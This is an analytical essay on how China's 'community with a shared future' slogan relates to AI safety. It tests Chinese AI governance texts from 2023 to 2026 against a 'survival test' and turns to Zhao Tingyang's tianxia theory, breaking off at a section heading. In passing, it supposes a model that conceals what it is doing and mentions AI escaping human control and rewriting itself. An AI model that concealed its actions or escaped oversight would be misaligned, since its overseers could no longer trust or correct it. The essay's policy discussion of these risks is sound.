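# China's "community with a shared future for mankind" as an account of the common human interest in AI safety

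## Where the phrase comes from, and what "thin" and "thick" mean

"Community with a shared future for mankind" (in Chinese, *renlei mingyun gongtongti*) is the Chinese government's name for the world order it wants. Chinese leaders have applied the phrase to trade, public health, nuclear weapons, the sea and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), in which his government wrote that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity". That May, several hundred AI researchers and company heads, most of them in the West, had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

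The Chinese sentence may mean what the Western one means. But the future of humanity includes who grows rich from a technology and who writes the rules for it, as well as survival, and the wording alone doesn't show which of these the Chinese government had in mind. When the government published a white paper on global governance in June 2026, China Daily's *Nation outlines pathway to a more just, equitable world* (2026) quoted very similar words about governance in general, which "bears on the well-being of all humanity", and nobody would read those words as a warning of extinction. To understand what the sentence about AI commits its speakers to, we need to know the older phrase behind it and have some way to separate the wish to survive from whatever else comes with it.

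### Destiny and future

The term "community of destiny" is older than the full phrase. *The Birth of a Foreign Policy Catchphrase*, by the journalist Qian (2019), traces it through the archive of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and finds that it was at first used with disapproval. Stalin had attacked the Austrian socialist Otto Bauer for calling nations communities of destiny, and in 1965 the newspaper used the term in a hostile report on a treaty between Japan and South Korea. By 1977 it was a compliment, and Japan's prime minister applied it to China. In 2007 Hu Jintao, then China's leader, used it to describe the mainland and Taiwan.

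The earliest use of the phrase with "for mankind" that Qian found is in a January 1989 article by Yang Yunzhong in a Shanghai economics journal. Yang thought that science and technology had made humanity into one community and that war no longer served its purposes. People who fear advanced AI now say something fairly close to this. Qian shows no connection between Yang's article and the Party's later use of the phrase.

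The full phrase entered official use on 8 November 2012, in Hu's last report to a Party congress. In the bilingual text, China Daily's *Continuing to Promote the Noble Cause of Peace and Development of Mankind* (2012), Hu observed that mankind has only one earth to live on. He then asked countries to be aware that human beings share "a community of common destiny". He explained that this meant a country should take account of others' legitimate concerns while pursuing its own interests, and help others develop as it develops itself. In the same paragraph he called for respect for sovereignty and for every people's right to choose its own social system.

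Xi took up the phrase in Moscow four months later. In that speech, *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Peace and Development* (2013), he treated the community as already existing, because countries depended on one another more than ever. On that basis, he called for dignity, development and security for all countries. He also insisted that outsiders should keep out of a country's internal affairs, telling the students that only the wearer knows whether the shoes fit.

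The official English changed from "common destiny" to "shared future" with Xi's speech to the United Nations in September 2015, while the Chinese stayed the same. Chen, in *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, thinks officials came to see that "destiny" suggests inevitability and might remind foreigners of earlier talk of "co-prosperity" that served as a cover for expansion. Qian gives a similar explanation, but both infer this without citing an official who said so. Not everyone adopted the new wording at once. The president of the General Assembly still used the old wording in front of Xi in January 2017, at the United Nations' *High Level Meeting on 'Building the Community of Common Destiny of Mankind'*. "Mankind" has since given way to "humanity" in much official English. Tobin (2018), in *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance*, wrote that the phrase in English "lands with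 a soft thud".

The change in English wording matters a little here because *mingyun* means fate, and people who share a fate may perish together, while people who share a future could simply have plans. The older English was therefore closer to a warning about survival. But political speakers in China had long used *mingyun* for a choice between programmes, as Mao did in a 1945 speech on the "two destinies" open to China, his Party's and its rival's. So the Chinese word doesn't settle whether the phrase is a warning about survival either.

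Xi explained the phrase most fully in his Geneva speech of 18 January, *Work Together to Build a Community of Shared Future for Mankind* (2017). He said that humanity has no second home, spoke of a duty to later generations, and called the links between countries "crucial for human survival". He wanted states to destroy all nuclear weapons over time. He also called sovereign equality the most important norm between states and set out five goals: lasting peace, common security, common prosperity, openness between civilisations, and a clean environment. He raised survival early in the speech as a reason to care, but his goals went far beyond it.

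The Party put the phrase into its own constitution that October. The Chinese Communist Party's *Resolution on Amending the CCP Constitution* (2017) lists it alongside the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and the Party's absolute leadership of the army. The national legislature added the phrase to the state constitution on 11 March 2018, in a set of amendments approved by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018). The National People's Congress' *Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) places it in the preamble, shortly after the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence (among them respect for sovereignty and non-interference) and just before a sentence against imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism.

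Neither constitutional text defines the phrase. Rolland (2018), in *Beijing's Vision for a Reshaped International Order*, found no official definition, although Xi had by then used the phrase in public more than a hundred times. She did find "communities" of increasing scope, with Pakistan, Southeast Asia, Africa, and finally everyone. Other governments have noticed how much the phrase could mean. Chen records that in June 2020 India joined five Western countries in objecting to "shared vision for a common future" in a United Nations anniversary declaration because it sounded like Chinese political language.

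### From one Earth to a programme

The closest thing to an official definition is the State Council Information Office's *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), a white paper that China's cabinet issued on 26 September, three weeks before the 2023 Initiative. It opens with claims that would be familiar to Western writers on existential risk, namely that there is only one Earth, that it faces both known and unknown crises, and that whether civilisation can survive them "has become an existential issue".

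The second step is interdependence. Trade and information technology, including AI, have connected countries so closely that none can be safe or prosperous alone. The world's 190-odd states are in one big boat, and if their competition turns vicious enough, or turns into war, they will certainly destroy themselves. The next step is a diagnosis that the world is short of peace, development, security and governance, with the lack of sound AI governance being part of the governance shortage. A reader needs very few convictions to accept the argument up to this point.

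Under the long programme that follows, states should keep their economies open and stop trying to "decouple" from China. They should form partnerships instead of alliances, respect one another's core interests and political systems, and keep the United Nations at the centre of world affairs. They should also promote the "common values of humanity", which are peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. The Chinese government distinguishes these from the "universal values" that, in its view, a handful of Western countries have defined for everyone else, and it accepts that each civilisation may understand the common values in its own way. AI comes up again in the part on economic globalisation, which calls for rules that guard "the red line of human security" and balance the interests of all countries, especially developing ones.

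The document mostly asserts that its programme follows from the image of everyone being in one boat. The image implies that no country should sink the boat, but not that countries can't have closer ties with some than with others, or that they must all sell each other computer chips. One claim could help connect the image to the programme, which is that "non-development is the biggest threat to security". If that were true, development policy would be a matter of survival. But the document gives no evidence for ranking non-development first, and the ranking seems at odds with its description elsewhere of nuclear war as a sword hanging over humanity.

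A sympathetic reader could make the better argument that poorer states will not follow safety rules they had no part in writing and gain nothing from, so a fairer order is a means to a safer one. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how governments behave, and the white paper doesn't defend it.

Xi has added four further initiatives to the programme. The Global Development Initiative (2021) provides money and projects for the United Nations' 2030 development goals, including a four-billion-dollar fund. The Global Security Initiative (2022) sets out a doctrine of security through dialogue and partnership. The Chinese central government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) lists AI fifteenth among the initiative's twenty fields for cooperation. The Global Civilization Initiative (2023) promotes respect for the diversity of civilisations, along with the common values.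 The Global Governance Initiative (2025) aims to reform the system of global governance itself, in which countries of the Global South should have more of a voice, according to Xinhua's *Global Governance Initiative responds to challenges of times* (2026).

### Thin and thick

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer offers a vocabulary for analysing such a programme in *Thick and Thin* (1994), which begins with television pictures of a march in Prague in 1989. Some marchers carried signs that read simply "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer had never lived under a communist government and knew little of Czech culture, yet he understood the signs at once and felt he could have joined in. The marchers wanted their leaders to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests; they were not defending a theory of truth.

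That is a thin demand: people with very different values can accept it, because it assumes so little. When the same marchers later sat down to design a health service, Walzer expected them to argue from their own history and their own idea of a good society, and he saw no reason why outsiders should adopt the result. Demands of that sort, which depend on a fuller view of justice, culture, political order or the good life, are thick. (Philosophers also call words like "cruel" thick and words like "bad" thin. That is a separate distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains.)

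For example, the residents of a block of flats might agree to keep the fire stairs clear. One has small children, another is thinking about the insurance, and a third believes that God commands her to look after her neighbours. They can all keep the rule without agreeing about God. If somebody then proposed that the residents eat together every Sunday and let the oldest family decide disputes, good neighbours might refuse, because the proposal rests on a view of how people ought to live.

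A demand can be thin or thick, and so can a person's reason for accepting it. The devout neighbour has a thick reason for a thin rule. Similarly, if a Chinese philosopher defends human control of AI by appeal to *tianxia*, the classical idea of "all under heaven" as a single order, the reason is thick, but the rule may still be one that anybody could sign. A thick demand can also have a thin reason. The resident who wants Sunday dinners might say that people who never meet will never remember the stairs. Since his reason is about fire, the sensible reply is to ask whether he is right about the effect of dinners. The white paper's claim about development and security calls for the same reply.

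"Morality is thick from the beginning," Walzer wrote. On his account, people do not start from a small shared morality and then add local detail. The thin part comes into view only on special occasions, usually in a crisis. An American who condemns torture will probably do it in the language of rights, which belongs to a thick morality too. So it is no objection to a Chinese demand about survival that it is expressed in terms of harmony or socialism, since every such demand is expressed in the terms of some thick morality.

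Walzer also doubted that supposedly neutral procedures are neutral. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had hoped that rules for fair discussion could serve as a moral minimum for everyone. Walzer replied that such rules require free and equal speakers, and so already assume much of democratic morality. One can make a similar point about the white paper's demand that all countries write international rules together. This procedure assumes that the parties whose equality matters are states, whatever their size and however they treat their citizens.

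Walzer's minimum is too large for the present purpose, because a bare concern for human survival is thinner than anything he had in mind. He expected the minimum to contain rules against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny, and he invited his readers to imagine the Prague march taking place in Rangoon or Beijing. A treaty that kept humanity alive and left every tyrant in office would fall well short of that minimum.

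### The survival test

A *modus vivendi* is an agreement that governments keep because it suits their own interests, not because they share values. If those interests or the balance of power change, they have no other reason to keep it.

The American philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), contrasted this with an overlapping consensus, in which people of different faiths and philosophies accept the same political principles as morally right, each for reasons from their own outlook. Because they think the principles are right, they keep to them even after power shifts in their favour.

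A pact on AI could be of either kind. The survival test applies to each demand in the pact separately. A demand passes if a state could accept it for no reason other than wanting human beings to survive.

Suppose a treaty had this clause: "Each party shall keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, and shall warn the others at once if it loses control of an AI system that could cause mass death." A monarchy, a one-party state and a liberal democracy could all sign it even if they despised one another's institutions. No government likes to admit a failure to its rivals, but the wish to survive gives each of them a reason to sign.

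Suppose another clause read: "Each party shall respect the others' chosen path of development in governing AI, and shall lift its limits on selling them advanced chips." A government that cared only about survival would have no obvious reason to sign, and might refuse because it thought fewer chips in fewer hands were safer. Other governments could have good reasons to sign, such as sovereignty, fairness or trade, but those are commitments beyond survival, so the clause fails.

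A state might accept the second clause to get the first. Survival would then explain the bargain, but the second clause would still fail the test by itself. People who agree on the test can also disagree about its results because they disagree about the facts of AI. For example, if countries without access to chips turned out to build reckless systems in secret, the half of the second clause about chips would begin to pass.

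A demand can fail the test and still be right. The white paper calls for developing countries to share in the benefits of new technology, and one can think justice plainly requires this while granting that humanity could survive without it. A government that signs a thin demand also may not mean it. In January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which is about as thin as a demand can be. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine, and its president put his nuclear forces on alert.

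## What China's government says about AI and humanity's common interest

The official Chinese case for governing AI in common starts from dangers that no government can stop at its own border. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), gives the fullest recent version in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan writes that in 2026 criminals used open-source tools to mass-produce fakes that quickly stirred up opinion in several countries. Others used AI to attack water and power systems in a number of cities, and the attacks were traced to more than one country. A single flaw in a widely used open model, which anyone can download and run, harmed companies in dozens of countries. Finally, Qing Yuan writes that advanced models could develop goals at odds with human expectations and perhaps threaten human survival.

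The second premise is that few countries have the technology. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, a small number of developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the venture capital. Countries without computing power, or without data in their own languages, get few of the benefits and adapt to rules that others write. Yet Xi (2026) said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech to a Shanghai conference in July, that AI "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". A defender of the official view could add that if people everywhere supplied what the models learned from, it is hard to see why so few should own the result.

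China's government argues that countries that have never trained a model still bear the risks of AI, so it would be unfair for others to keep the profits and make the rules. It concludes that the common interest includes both development and security, and that all states should decide on both as equals. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, compared the two to the wings of a bird. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) told a meeting in Xi'an, "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development."

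Someone could hold this position without caring at all about Chinese power, but its clauses express much more than a wish to survive.

### The 2023 Initiative, clause by clause

Xi announced the Initiative at a Belt and Road forum. Five days later Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) listed the Initiative under five agenda items, from sustainable development to the treaty against biological weapons.

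In the first of the preamble's three paragraphs, the government sets AI's huge opportunities beside its unpredictable risks and ends with the sentence about the future of humanity. The Chinese text of that sentence, which China (2025) submitted to a United Nations commission with the English, uses *mingyun*, as does the shared-future phrase. In the second paragraph, the government asks states to "put equal emphasis on development and security" and to build open and fair mechanisms, which it says will help to build a community with a shared future. It therefore presents the community as something good AI governance would contribute to, rather than as a premise from which the rules follow. In the third paragraph, it calls for states to exchange information, prevent risks jointly, and develop standards based on broad consensus.

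The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, then makes eleven proposals. Many of them combine different kinds of demands, so the table splits them into 23 and applies the survival test to each. The original is unnumbered, and the numbers in the table follow its order.

| Proposal | Demand | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop AI to raise human wellbeing, while keeping society safe and respecting rights | Fails | Wellbeing and rights go beyond staying alive |
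| 1 | Use AI for sustainable development, the climate and biodiversity | Doubtful | Depends on how great a threat climate change is |
| 2 | Respect sovereignty and obey local law when supplying AI abroad | Fails | Protects the authority of states |
| 2 | Do not use AI to manipulate opinion or meddle in another state's affairs | Fails | Protects existing political systems |
| 3 | Follow international law and the common values of humanity | Fails | Asks for agreement on a list of values |
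| 3 | Keep AI from terrorists, extremists and organised criminals | Passes | A small group with a very deadly weapon endangers everyone |
| 3 | Take care with military AI, above all in major countries | Passes | A mistake could start a great war |
| 4 | Give every state an equal right to develop and use AI | Fails | A demand of fairness between states |
| 4 | Share knowledge and release AI as open source | Fails | Spreads the benefits, and possibly the dangers |
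| 4 | Draw no ideological lines and form no exclusive groups against others' AI | Fails | Some states might limit others' AI for safety's sake |
| 4 | Do not disrupt the supply of AI through monopolies or coercion | Fails | The same |
| 5 | Test AI systems and manage them by level of risk | Passes | Finds dangerous systems early |
| 5 | Make AI explainable, predictable and open to review and tracing | Passes | People cannot correct what they cannot inspect |
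| 5 | Keep AI under human control at all times | Passes | Uncontrolled AI could kill or disempower everyone |
| 6 | Protect privacy and data by law | Fails | A right that humanity could survive without |
| 7 | Avoid bias and discrimination | Fails | A demand of justice |
| 8 | Set ethical rules, reviews and lines of responsibility | Doubtful | Depends on which ethics |
| 9 | Decide by consensus, with wide participation and respect for national differences | Fails | A view about who should rule, and how |
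| 9 | Follow the technology, assess its risks and share good practice | Passes | Warns every state of danger |
| 10 | Build tools for governing AI, and use AI against AI's own risks | Passes | Improves defences |
| 11 | Give developing countries more voice, and all countries equal rules | Fails | A demand of fairness between states |
| 11 | Help developing countries catch up in AI and in governing it | Doubtful | Joins two very different kinds of help |
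| 11 | Discuss a United Nations body to govern AI | Doubtful | Depends on what the body would do |

Seven demands pass, twelve fail and four are doubtful. The climate clause is doubtful because somebody who believes that warming could end civilisation has a survival reason to want AI's help with it, but hardly a reason to want everything that comes under sustainable development. An ethics committee protects everybody's life when it stops a reckless experiment, but the eighth proposal also asks it to guard the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups", which is a different job.

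The last proposal contains the other two doubtful cases, help for poorer countries and a United Nations body. Teaching a poorer country's officials to inspect and secure AI systems would make the world safer. Helping the same country build more powerful systems might make the world safer or more dangerous, and people who want only to survive could disagree about which. The government proposed only that states discuss the United Nations body. Some of the people who most fear extinction would like an agency that can inspect laboratories, but an agency that mostly handed out training places would have little to do with their fear.

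Even if all four doubtful demands counted as passes, only eleven of the 23 would pass, slightly less than half. The exact count is only a rough guide, though, because it depends on how one divides the sentences into demands. The fourth proposal alone accounts for four of the failures. Counting the second and fourth proposals as one demand each would reduce the failures from twelve to eight.

The fifth and tenth proposals pass in full, while the second, fourth, sixth and seventh fail entirely. The layout doesn't mark the demands about survival as more urgent than the others. The sentence about human control comes in the middle of the fifth proposal, after explainability and the accuracy of data. It places the duty on "R&D entities", meaning the companies and institutes that build AI, and no state promises there to keep its own systems under control.

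Some clauses also pass easily because they require little or nothing. On military AI, the Chinese government asks for "a prudent and responsible attitude", which almost any defence ministry would say it already has. A pass also doesn't show why the government wants something. It may want AI under control for the sake of human survival, the Party's survival, or both.

The Chinese text differs from the English in a few places that matter for the test. In English the government opposes exclusive groups that "obstruct other countries from developing AI". In Chinese it opposes those that do so *maliciously*, and it uses the same adverb about cutting supply chains. Under the Chinese wording, an American official who limits chip sales because he fears an accident could reply that he bears no malice, although the text doesn't specify who would judge that. The Chinese version of the second proposal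 is stricter than the English, because it says suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of the receiving country's law as well as obey it.

The phrase "social security" in the first proposal translates *shehui anquan*, which means the safety of society, not pensions. *Anquan* is the ordinary word for both "safety" and "security", so it can refer to accidents, attacks or threats to the state in a single text, and an English translator has to choose between the two words.

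### The 2025 plan

In the two years after the Initiative, the government wrote mostly about development. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, in the texts China submitted, has a section on safety, but it mostly covers data, privacy, hacking and crime. A plan from September 2024 offered developing countries joint laboratories, training and ten workshops by the end of 2025.

The annual World AI Conference in Shanghai then issued a longer document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), on 26 July 2025. It has six principles: AI for good, respect for sovereignty, development goals, safety and controllability, fairness, and open cooperation. China Daily (2025) said the principle on development goals "sits at the center", and the thirteen points that follow support this description. Most are about growth and what it needs: industry, data centres,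 open-source software, datasets, electricity and standards. The plan encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" in its second point.

The tenth point covers safety. Much of it repeats the fifth proposal of 2023, on tests, risk levels and tracing. It adds the sharing of information about threats and an emergency response to them, both of which a government concerned only with survival would want. The twelfth point also suggests platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments.

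The later text omits the shared-future phrase, the common values of humanity, the attack on exclusive groups and the clause on military AI. It also drops the sentence about keeping AI under human control, leaving only the word "controllability" in the opening paragraph and again among the principles.

No official seems to have explained the omissions. The plan was issued in the name of a conference, and China Daily described it as a joint initiative of China and its partners, so the drafters may have cut whatever sounded too Chinese or too confrontational. That would explain why the phrase and any mention of exclusive groups are missing, but not the omission of human control, which hardly any partner would have disputed. More likely, the drafters were thinking about growth and thought one word was enough on control.

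The Chinese text still alludes to the old metaphor of people crossing a river in the same boat. Where the English has "only through global solidarity", the Chinese has *tong qiu gong ji*, a pun that replaces "boat" in the idiom with "globe".

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended it in person. He began with four questions, the first of which was "How to get along with thinking machines?", and then made four observations: states should develop AI openly; be aware of its risks and keep it secure and controllable; protect the variety of civilisations; and improve global governance. His speech brought back the principle of human control, which the 2025 plan had omitted.

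Xi's second observation is the important one for the survival test. He began by saying that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that states should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. The Chinese terms distinguish risks that arise within the technology from risks that arise from its use. In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the analyst Rebecca Arcesati thought this a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models, though she found it unclear whether China's leaders share the concerns of the international AI safety community. Xiaomeng Lu noted in the same forum that leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks or mention it only out of duty, but this time it had a paragraph near the top.

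Next, states should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". A government that cared only about survival could agree to everything up to this point.

In the last sentence, Xi asked states to join in opposing the "overstretching" of national security where AI is concerned, and said that no one should place one country's security over that of others.

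In this sentence, Xi was probably talking about trade. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took him to be criticizing the treatment of AI as a security matter, at a time when export controls and blacklists were restricting access to advanced technology. Qing Yuan later made the same complaint about overextended security and tied it directly to several rounds of unilateral export controls. If that is what Xi meant, he was asking the United States to give up measures it defends on safety grounds, and the sentence fails the test for the same reason as the 2023 clause on supply chains. The sentence could also mean that a government that rushes to build a dangerous system to be secure against its rivals makes everyone less safe, itself included. Any state that wishes to survive has reason to object to that, so on this reading the sentence passes,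 like the ones before it.

The change of subject is harder to see in Chinese because the speech uses the same word throughout. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi 2026), the Chinese text of the speech, uses *anquan* for the safety that AI needs, the line that states must hold, and the national security that they mustn't overstretch.

Near the end of the speech, Xi returned to danger, saying that with AI advancing so fast, states must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control (*shikong*) as a risk specific to AI. Xi had raised it in January, at a study session of the Party's Politburo, about future technologies in general. The demand clearly passes. But Xi didn't say who or what might lose control, or how bad it would be, and he didn't mention extinction. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary that afternoon, *President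 Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept "always under human control" but left out the sentence about loss of control. This is only weak evidence about priorities, because any summary leaves something out.

The ministry kept the other new warning. In his fourth observation, Xi called for helping the Global South to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". According to analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026), the idea draws on a story Chinese people have long told about how their country suffered from falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. The speech discusses the steam engine, electricity and the internet before AI, and on this view each of them left some people behind. The demand fails the survival test, since humanity survived the age of steam despite its injustices. It is still a serious demand, and Xi committed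 resources to it: 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centers with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for thirty countries. He also welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has 29 founding members and is outside the United Nations system, as Caixin Global (2026) reported.

The speech contains stronger warnings about AI's dangers than the 2023 Initiative and less about the state. Xi didn't use the word "sovereignty" or mention military AI. He didn't use the shared-future phrase either, and the nearest he came was a closing wish for "a brighter future for humanity".

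*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by the news site Jiemian, makes the most specific safety demands of any text discussed so far. It says leading companies should proceed prudently and fit their large models with "necessary guardrails". It also says AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, need clear limits on what they may decide and some means of tracing what they have done. These demands take up three or four of its fifteen points, and most of the rest are about growth, data, energy, trade and development.

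### How scholars tie the speech to the phrase

Xi had left the phrase out of his speech, so others added it. Five weeks later in Xi'an, Sun named the community with a shared future first among the ideas that Xi had contributed to the world's response to AI. Two scholars went into more detail in the *People's Daily* that August, and each had to decide which part of the speech the phrase belonged to.

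Wei Liang is vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. His article *为携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系贡献中国方案* ("Contributing a Chinese solution to a just and equitable global AI governance system", Wei 2026) opens with the claim that AI governance concerns the fate of all humanity, then gives three reasons for states to cooperate.

One is the speed of the technology. Wei writes that the length of software tasks the best agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. Another is that risks spread. He lists many: machines that act on their own and blur the line of human responsibility, deepfakes, a single fault that brings down a banking or transport network, people who grow too attached to chatbots, and lost jobs. He says that value alignment, or getting AI to act on human values, is a problem that urgently needs solving. But he raises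 it in a sentence about ethics and emotional dependence, without suggesting that a misaligned system might kill anyone.

Wei uses the shared-future phrase in his remaining reason, that countries should share what AI brings. He writes that opportunities should be open to the whole world and that the whole world must bear the risks together. He complains that some countries build walls and cut ties, and that the Global South is short of talent, data and computing power. He argues that countries can take part, decide and benefit as equals only if people look at AI in the light of a shared future.

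Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a similar choice in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three paths by which China leads the global governance of AI", 2026). He places the standing of human beings, the development of all countries, security for everyone, and a variety of civilisations within one framework. His passage on human control is about dignity. He writes that algorithms must not replace people's own judgments of value, and that nobody should use the technology to manipulate society or violate rights.

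Chen Zhimin argues that equal participation and the diversity of civilisations are important sources of legitimacy for any global system. He concludes that this concern for fair rights, fair opportunities, fair rules and diversity is the "concrete expression" of the shared-future idea in AI governance.

Wei and Chen Zhimin both explained the phrase in terms of fairness, and Chen Zhimin added culture. Neither wrote that humanity shares a future because an uncontrolled machine would end it for everybody, though both knew Xi's lines about human control and Chen Zhimin quotes them. Wei does mention shared risk in the paragraph where he explains the phrase, and two newspaper articles aren't enough to establish what an official formula means. But they do show how well-placed scholars explained it in the Party's own newspaper a month after the speech.

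### Who speaks for humanity, and what gives way

Wei comes closest to saying who speaks for humanity when he writes that all countries should hold the world's fate in common, write its rules together, run its affairs together and share the results. On this view, governments speak for humanity. The 2023 Initiative is also open to companies, institutes, civil organisations and individuals, but it gives equal rights only to countries. A citizen who thinks her government is wrong about AI has no separate standing in it.

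Equality among states also raises a practical problem. The Initiative calls for "consensus-based decision-making". If that means everyone must agree, one government can block a safety rule that the rest consider vital. If it means broad agreement, the government doesn't say who decides when agreement is broad enough. Few countries have companies that can build the most dangerous systems, yet the Initiative asks major countries to take special care only in its military clause, which the later texts dropped. The government also doesn't say who the humans in "human control" are. They could be a company's engineers, a ministry or the public.

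The other gap is the lack of guidance for when the two halves of the common interest, development and security, conflict. Suppose a company has trained a model that would greatly help clinics in poor countries, but the company's tests show that the model sometimes conceals what it is doing. An instruction to "put equal emphasis on development and security" doesn't settle whether the company should release it. If the company releases the model as open source, as the fourth proposal recommends, terrorists can get it too, which the third proposal calls on states to prevent. Nobody can recall the model after that.

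Officials seem to have noticed this last problem. In 2023 the government wanted AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms", with no exceptions. The 2025 plan limits the free flow to "non-sensitive" resources, and in 2026 the chair asked for openness "in a responsible manner". These limits are a real concession to safety, though the government did not announce them as one. In his own speech, Xi encourages open source without qualification.

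China's government mostly uses images to describe how AI development should be balanced against safety. Sun uses the image of a bird, and Xi said that the "fine steed" of AI should gallop "with both speed and stability". Yao (2026), in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, reads the chair's statement as a search for "dynamic balance" between too many restrictions and too few. Sun also said that there is no development without security, which would put safety first if he meant it strictly. But the cabinet's 2023 white paper ranks a lack of development as the biggest threat to security, which would make development the priority.

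*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (*Qiushi*, 2026), an essay named after Xi's speech, appeared on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November 2026. It takes a firmer position, calling for red lines that no one may cross, but it doesn't say where the lines are. The same passage asks states to leave industry reasonable room for experiment and to respect each country's right to choose its own way of governing AI. It also advises starting with easy subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. That may be sensible diplomacy, but it leaves the questions about survival until last. Even Qing Yuan's essay, which warns about human survival, doesn't call for a slowdown, as jacquesthibs (2026) observed in *Trump on superintelligence*.

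The Chinese wording of Xi's sentence about loss of control comes closest to a rule. The English version lists things that states must do now that AI is moving quickly. In the Chinese version, the faster the technology advances, the more promptly states must perfect their measures against losing control of it. Safety must therefore keep pace with development, but Xi did not say what should happen if it can't.

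## Tianxia: from superintelligence to a world political order

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, is much more specific than Xi about how the world should deal with an AI that escapes control. He wants the most advanced machines to carry a device that destroys them if they try to rewrite themselves. He also wants an authority above all states that can stop anyone from taking such risks, and he bases his case for it on *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

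Zhao was writing about tianxia long before he wrote about AI. He published *The Tianxia System* in Chinese in 2005 and a fuller version of the theory in 2016, which appeared in English in 2021 as *All under Heaven*. His argument about AI therefore combines a new danger with an older political theory, and readers need some knowledge of the theory to see how much of his conclusion comes from the danger.

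### The world as the first political unit

The word *tianxia* means the earth, the hearts of all peoples, and an institution for governing the whole world. In *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept ‘All-under-Heaven’ (Tian-xia,天下)*, Zhao (2006) wants all three together. At present only the earth exists, so he says that we live in a "non-world". In a later paper, *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, he compares this condition to Thomas Hobbes's lawless state of nature.

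Zhao takes his model from the Zhou dynasty, which came to power around 1046 BC. Zhao (2008) explains in *Debating China's Future* that its founders had to keep the loyalty of many potentially stronger states, and did so by designing a system those states would want to belong to. On his account, the lesser states kept their own armies, economies and cultures. The centre decided whether their rulers were legitimate, but otherwise stepped in only when one state made war on another.

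As Zhao describes it, Western political theory starts with individuals, builds states out of them and treats the world as the relations between states. He starts with the world and makes states subordinate parts of it. The United Nations, which Zhao calls "more of a political market for nations", doesn't meet this standard because its members bargain there for their national interests.

Zhao's tianxia includes everyone and has no outside, so it has no foreigners or heretics to treat as enemies. He put the idea in economic terms at a Berlin seminar in November 2019, where ten other scholars questioned him about his 2016 book. The owners of a factory that poisons a river, he argued, may not care about people downstream in another country, but if upstream and downstream belong to one system, the damage is an internal cost that the system has to deal with. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and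 colleagues, presents the exchange in Chinese.

Zhao also puts relations before individuals. He says he doesn't deny the value of the individual, but he rejects it as the starting point for politics because nobody can exist without other people. Many liberals would reject the consequences of this view. In the 2006 paper he concedes that interfering with a person's liberty may be an unacceptable mistake, but he ranks damage to harmony as the first political mistake.

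Zhao Tingyang derives what he calls relational rationality from the priority of relations. It means minimising mutual hostility before maximising one's own gain. He defends it in *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?* with an "imitation test", which assumes that players each want as much as possible and copy any strategy that works. If one state profited from stealing another's AI models, for example, others would learn to steal too, and soon each would spend more on guards than it gained from theft. A hostile strategy therefore fails once everyone has copied it, while a strategy that puts coexistence first still benefits them when everyone uses it.

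In Berlin the philosopher Walter Pfannkuche doubted that this required a new kind of rationality. He argued that selfish people can also work out that nobody will cooperate with a cheat, and so decide to keep their agreements. Zhao replied with figurative sums. Selfish players may divide things fairly (1+1=2), but usually they ruin each other (1−1=0) or one takes all (2+0=2), whereas people who trust one another can make 1+1=3. He gave the example of Chinese villagers who used to help with each other's houses and harvests without keeping accounts. The example shows that trust is worth having, but it doesn't answer Pfannkuche's claim that selfish people can reach it too. If Pfannkuche is right, rival governments could keep a pact on AI without adopting Zhao's philosophy.

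### The improvement rule

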